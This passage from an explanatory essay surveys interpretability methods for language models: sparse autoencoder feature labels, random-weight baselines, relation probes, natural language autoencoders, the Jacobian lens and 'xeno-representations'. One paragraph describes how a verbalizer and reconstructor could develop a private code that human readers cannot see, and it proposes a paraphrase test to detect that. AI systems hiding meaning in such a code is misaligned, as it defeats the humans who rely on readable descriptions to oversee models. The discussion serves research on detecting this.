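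An activation can hold more features than it has numbers, as long as few of them are active together. Suppose an activation has two numbers and there are three features, with evenly spaced directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Let the rows of **W** be the same three directions and the constants be 0. For the activation (2, 0), the dot products with the rows are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns the negative ones into 0, so only the first feature is active, and 2 × (1, 0) rebuilds the activation exactly. Real autoencoders use this on a large scale. One that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 numbers each, has about 128,000 features.

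### A feature for business that promotes war

To label a feature, researchers usually run the model on a large collection of text, find the passages where the feature is most active, and have another language model describe what those passages have in common. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares these input-based labels with two kinds of output-based label.

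One method multiplies the feature's direction by the model's output table to score every token in the vocabulary. A language model then writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The other method runs the model on 32 random passages, fixes the feature at a high value and finds the tokens whose scores change most. Only the second method intervenes on the model, but both examine what the feature does rather than what activates it.

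A label based on what activates a feature can differ a lot from one based on how the feature affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is most active on sentences about competition in business and finance, but strengthening it makes the model write about war. They combine the two labels and conclude that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

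If the feature has a content, there should be cases in which it is wrong, and each candidate label implies a different set of such cases. Suppose the feature is active on the first and third of these sentences but not the second.

| Sentence | Feature | If it represents business rivalry | If it represents war | If it represents a conflict that people call a war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The two supermarkets cut their prices again." | Active | Correct | False alarm | Correct |
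| "The army crossed the river at dawn." | Inactive | Correct | Missed | Missed |
| "The parties are fighting over school textbooks." | Active | False alarm | False alarm | Correct |

None of the labels fits all three sentences. "A conflict that people call a war, though nobody is shooting" would fit, but a researcher could add a clause for every new exception. If the label is revised to fit every activation, no activation can count as an error, and the label only records what the feature does.

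Gur-Arieh and colleagues would not see this as a problem, because they hold that a feature's causal role determines which concept it represents. A conceptual role theorist could agree. Coelho Mollo and Millière also require that training selected the feature because it responds to conflicts of this kind. Training might instead have selected it because it helps predict the word "war", which often follows "trade" and "bidding" in English phrases.

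Labels also tend to be noun phrases, which don't specify what kind of content a feature has. Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher David Chalmers's point that a network could represent whole facts as well as objects and properties. For example, "trade war" could label a feature that represents the concept of a trade war or one that represents the claim that a trade war is going on, and only the claim can be true or false.

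### How well the labels predict

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels for about 12,000 features and individual neurons from four language models. In the input test, a language model read a label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five.

For the output test, the researchers strengthened the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two randomly chosen features. A language model then read the label and chose which of the three sets of text the label described, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

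Input-based labels generally did better on the input test and output-based labels did better on the output test, often by as much as 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests. For Google's Gemma-2 2B, they scored 6 to 10 points higher than the best single method. If input-based labels stated what features mean, and features affected the output through their meanings, it would be hard to see why output-based labels add so much.

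The tests are fairly easy to pass. A feature active only on the word "beagle" could pass the input test with the label "animals", because some of the sentences about animals may mention beagles. The output test is noisy, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge, and a label can pass it by being better than two random alternatives.

They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, as with the feature for business and war. For another 23, the output-based label was a more general version of the input-based one. For the remaining 13, the labels had no clear relation. One of these has an input-based label about notable places, organisations and events, and an output-based label about self-reflection and purpose.

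A feature can also lack a label because the researchers' collection of texts contains nothing that activates it. Such features are called "dead", and they make up as many as 29% of the features in some of the Gemma-2 autoencoders. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts based on what the dead features promote. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features sampled from the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those sampled from its MLP blocks. Most of the successful prompts contained only one ordinary token after the marker that opens a text. The results are useful evidence that knowing a feature's effects can help researchers find what activates it, but weaker evidence that the feature has a meaning, because a lone token at the start of a text is an unusual input.

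### Features in a network that has learned nothing

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Automated scoring rated the resulting features about as interpretable as features from trained transformers. Because the random transformers had learned nothing, a high interpretability score alone doesn't show that a feature is something a model learned to use in its computation.

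Even a network with random weights gives each token its own input vector, and later layers transform these vectors without making them all alike. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active whenever the text contains "Tuesday". The label "the word 'Tuesday'" would be accurate and easy to understand, but the feature would reflect a pattern in the text, not anything the network learned.

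Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that the random network shows a fault in the scoring, not in the features of trained models. That seems right, but it means a good input-based label isn't evidence that a feature belongs to the model's own computation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite similar evidence from a trained model, in which Jing Huang and others found in 2023 that neurons with clear labels did not influence what the model did with the concepts in those labels.

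Their outputs should help to tell the two networks apart. In a trained model, strengthening a "Tuesday" feature might promote "Wednesday", "meeting" and "morning". If a network's output table is random too, the same change will promote an arbitrary list of tokens. A stronger test would be to replace the "Tuesday" feature with the "Friday" feature in a trained model and ask what day comes next. The answer "Saturday" would show that the model uses the feature as a day of the week.

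### When the autoencoder gets bigger

Features can also split or merge when researchers change the size of the autoencoder. The penalty on active features can cause this by itself. Suppose a model's activation for a phrase such as "red circle" is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. The three colour directions and three shape directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

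| Features available | What each feature responds to | Active features for "red circle" | Size of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | One colour or one shape | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 9 | One combination of colour and shape | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both autoencoders can rebuild every activation perfectly, but the larger one has a smaller penalty if it learns the combinations. It then has three features that involve red and none for red itself, although the model stores red as a separate direction. Someone who looked only at the larger autoencoder might conclude that the model has no general representation of red.

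Williams and colleagues respond by questioning whether there must be one correct way to divide a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms and cells without asking which level is the real one, and coarse and fine sets of features may likewise suit different purposes. This is a good answer when a feature for animals splits into features for dogs and cats, since both descriptions can be true.

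The size of an autoencoder affects which labels researchers get. One autoencoder might learn separate features for three colours and three shapes, while another learns nine combined features, such as "red circle". These two sets imply different things about the computation, and an intervention can sometimes show which labels pick out parts the model works with. A researcher could replace the red direction with the blue one in "red circle", "red square" and "red triangle", then ask the model about each shape's colour. If the same change makes the model answer "blue" in all three cases without changing the shapes, then red is a unit that the model uses. The nine combined features could describe the same results, but only as three separate changes that happen to have the same effect.

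### Features for synonyms and opposites

Sparse features can also help locate relations between words. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, took word pairs from WordNet, a database of relations between English words, and put them into neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B". They trained probes to recognise four relations from the activations of three models, then used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that mattered most for the probes' predictions. They added these features to sentences with unrelated words and removed them from sentences with related ones.

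The results were clearest for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where they changed 256 of the autoencoder's 32,768 features. The table gives the best accuracy in any layer, then how the changes affected the probe's choice among the four relations.

| Relation | Example | Probe's accuracy | Net increase in this label after adding the features | Pairs that lost the right label after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
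| Opposite | "happy", "sad" | 98% | 79 points | 62% |
| More specific | "dog", "beagle" | 84% | 75 points | 41% |
| More general | "dog", "animal" | 75% | 69 points | 35% |
| Synonym | "happy", "joyful" | 74% | 66 points | 24% |

Changing randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect. But Diera and Scherp measured all these effects on the probe, not on Llama's output, and they say they make no claim about Llama's predictions. They had selected the features because the probe relied on them, so it isn't surprising that changing them affected the probe. As with *h*₂ in the tiny network, a change can affect a probe without affecting the model's output.

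The study does contribute to the debate about distributional meaning. Simple measures of similarity between activations hardly separated opposites from synonyms in the middle layers of any model. The probe could separate them, so the activations did contain the difference. This supports conceptual role theorists, who need a model to distinguish "hot" from "cold" even though the words share neighbours. However, some of the probe's success with opposites may come from prefixes, which make pairs such as "happy" and "unhappy" easy to identify.

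A feature that seems to represent "more specific than" may partly represent certain kinds of word in certain positions. In "The word dog relates to beagle", the second word is more specific than the first, so swapping the two words makes the second more general. When Diera and Scherp reversed the pairs and changed the correct answers to match, the Llama probe's accuracy fell from 89% to 65% on pairs originally labelled more specific, and from 88% to 81% on pairs originally labelled more general.

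### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

Natural language autoencoders, a method from 2026, replace the list of features with ordinary sentences. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a written description. Another, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two together, with a reward for accurate reconstruction.

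In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Claude Opus 4.6 is completing a couplet, and the method's descriptions include a plan to end the line with "rabbit" before the model has written the word. Anyone can read these descriptions, whereas a sparse autoencoder would give a researcher a set of active features to interpret.

The reward measures how much information about the activation the description preserves, which isn't quite the same as either content or role. An activation depends only on the text up to that point, so a reconstructor that imitated the model well enough could rebuild the activation from an exact copy of that text. The copy would be a perfect description by this standard, but it wouldn't state what the activation represents. The rabbit example is more informative than a copy because the rhyme hasn't appeared yet, though a good reader of the first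 line might guess the rhyme without access to the activation.

The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code. If the verbalizer wrote "rabbit" whenever the model planned to use "habit", and the reconstructor learned to interpret it that way, the reconstruction would be just as good. Sullivan and Koller analyse this situation in RLVR, where language can drift under the reward but doesn't have to. A private code for the whole vocabulary is unlikely, because the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and, on the developers' own evaluations, become more informative during training, but particular words could still have private meanings.

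A researcher could apply the synonym test here by having an independent model paraphrase each description and checking whether the reconstructor still produces nearly the same activation. To test its role as well, she could change "rabbit" to "habit" in the description, put the rebuilt activation into Claude and see whether the couplet ends differently. If it did, the description would identify something the model uses, in roughly the terms a reader would understand.

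### Words that an activation is ready to produce

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, begin with an activation's effects. If someone changes an activation slightly in a middle layer, the final activations at that position and at later ones change slightly too. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in the output changes for a small change in each number of the input. Gurnee and colleagues average this table over many positions and a thousand prompts:

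*J* = E[ ∂**h**(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂**h**(middle layer, position *t*) ], for *t*′ ≥ *t*

They multiply an activation by *J* and then by the model's output table **U**, which gives a score for every token:

lens(**h**) = softmax(**U** norm(*J***h**))

Here "norm" rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1. A high value for "spider" means that activations like this one tend to make the model more likely to write "spider", either immediately or later. Averaging captures a general effect on the word's probability rather than one that depends on a single prompt. Each token also has its own direction in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the activations that can be formed by adding together a small number of these directions, typically up to 25.

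By definition, this Jacobian lens measures a role, an activation's tendency to raise the probability of certain words. An activation could raise the probability of "spider" without being about spiders, for instance if it did the same for every word that rhymes with "rider". But Gurnee and colleagues also ran experiments whose results don't follow from the definition.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swap the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changes from 8 to 6, the correct number for an ant. If the direction only made the word "ant" more likely, we would expect the model to write "ant" instead.

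The "spider" direction might have contained some of the direction for "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate word with swapping the answer. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier in the network, by about 17% of its depth, as expected if the model identifies the animal before working out the number of legs. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

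The method also supports something close to a commutation test. Replacing "France" with "China" in the activations changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the answers for China. The same swap had different effects in different sentences, and the content "China" explains all of them. In a set of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps gave the predicted answer, and 101 did at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. These results are the best evidence so far that a word attached to an activation can state its content, although about half of the swaps failed even at double strength.

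The lens is a less reliable guide to what the model is doing at a given moment. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish and did one of four kinds of task. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often for all four. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French".

| Task | Result after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | "French" |
| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
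| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Decide whether the passage changes language partway through | Still correct |

In the first two tasks, the direction meets Harding's conditions of information and use. In the other two, it carries information about the language, but the model gets that information from elsewhere. If the direction means "Spanish" in every case, then the model misrepresents the language after the swap but doesn't use that representation while it writes. Perhaps the direction has a narrower content, such as "the language to name if anyone asks". The label "Spanish" fits both descriptions, so we can't tell from the label which is correct.

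A similar experiment used line length. When asked to continue a passage, the model broke its lines at about the right width, but the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared when the model was asked how long the lines were, and replacing the forties with the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65. The model clearly had the information in both cases, but the lens shows only what the model has put into a form it can report or reason with. A word's absence from the lens therefore isn't evidence that the model doesn't represent the thing.

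The J-space, the part of an activation that can be named using the lens, is also small. Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for various concepts and found that only 6 to 7% of their variance lay in it. But swapping that part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the vector. This is a problem for any method that scores descriptions by reconstruction, because a description could account for 90% of an activation and leave out the part that determines the model's answer.

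Finally, each label in the lens is a token from the model's vocabulary, so it can be as ambiguous as any word on its own. When Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens found "orange". That could mean the colour, and the fruit is the obvious reading only because "lemon" and "fruit" also appeared. Concepts that take several tokens to write are harder to find with the standard lens.

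### Features without a human concept

All these methods attach human words to activations. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask in *Xeno-Interpretability* what happens if a model uses a distinction for which people have no adequate concept. They call such a distinction a xeno-representation. Researchers might be able to find it again in new prompts, measure it and change it with predictable results, but still be unable to state what it represents.

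They support the idea with a counting argument:

1. Every description in words, mathematics or code is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet, so the descriptions can be put in a numbered list.
2. A property of a model's internal state is a set of possible states. If there are infinitely many possible states, Cantor's theorem implies that there are too many such sets to put in a numbered list.
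3. There are therefore properties that no description picks out.

The mathematics is correct, but Pierucci and colleagues point out that real computers store numbers with finite precision. If a model has *N* possible states, it has 2*ᴺ* properties, and someone could in principle describe each property by listing the states that have it. There are still more properties than descriptions short enough to read.

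That gap exists for simple devices too. A digital thermometer that stores its reading in 16 bits has 65,536 possible states and so 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ (about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸) properties. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are only about 10²⁰⁰⁰ descriptions of up to a thousand characters, so nearly all the thermometer's properties are too complicated to describe that briefly. But nobody thinks it represents anything beyond the temperature. Most of its properties are arbitrary sets of readings that make no difference to what it does.

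Pierucci and colleagues accept this point about models. They count something as a representation only if it follows some regularity and plays a part in the computation, and they say that whether trained models have representations outside human concepts is an empirical question. The counting argument may be even less relevant than they allow, because a trained model is itself a finite list of weights and instructions. The part of the program that computes a distinction is a finite description of it, so no actual model could use a property that no finite string can describe.

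Models may use distinctions that can be described but don't match any concept that people have or could easily learn. Pierucci and colleagues argue reasonably that current methods would tend to miss them. Probes need labels, and researchers often judge sparse features by how easy they are to label, so they mostly report familiar concepts, whether or not those are mostly what models use.

They suggest looking for internal structures that recur across contexts and have specific effects when researchers change them, but whose proposed labels are all weak or unstable. For example, they imagine a feature that is active on a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late step that changes a program's result. "An expectation that turns out to be wrong" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be using something more exact.

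A missing label can have ordinary causes, so it doesn't by itself show that a feature represents a concept people lack. For the 13 features whose input-based and output-based labels both passed their tests but had no clear relation, the autoencoder may have merged two unrelated features, or the model that wrote the labels may have missed a familiar concept. The discs in Othello-GPT also had a stable internal structure but an unsatisfactory label until Nanda tried "mine" and "yours". People can also learn new concepts. English speakers have no single basic word for what Russian speakers call *goluboy*, but they can learn to apply the Russian word to lighter blues.

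Pierucci and colleagues also suggest that a model might use points between unrelated concepts, such as love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. They grant that the midpoint between two vectors always exists and is only interesting if the model uses it. In a simpler case, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' input vectors and gradually changed the proportions. In the early layers, the activation followed the mixture smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other, and it switched abruptly as the proportions changed. For these pairs at least, the model didn't treat the midpoint as a third concept. The result may not extend to love and a theorem, which aren't natural alternatives in a sentence the way two countries are.

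If researchers found a good candidate, they could document its role in detail but would have trouble showing that it has content, because Harding's conditions all start with a named property. For a feature with no label, researchers would first have to specify the property some other way, perhaps with a long program that sorts texts into those that should activate the feature and those that shouldn't. If the feature then misfired on some text and the model made the mistake that the program predicted, they would have evidence of a false representation, even without a word for what it was about.
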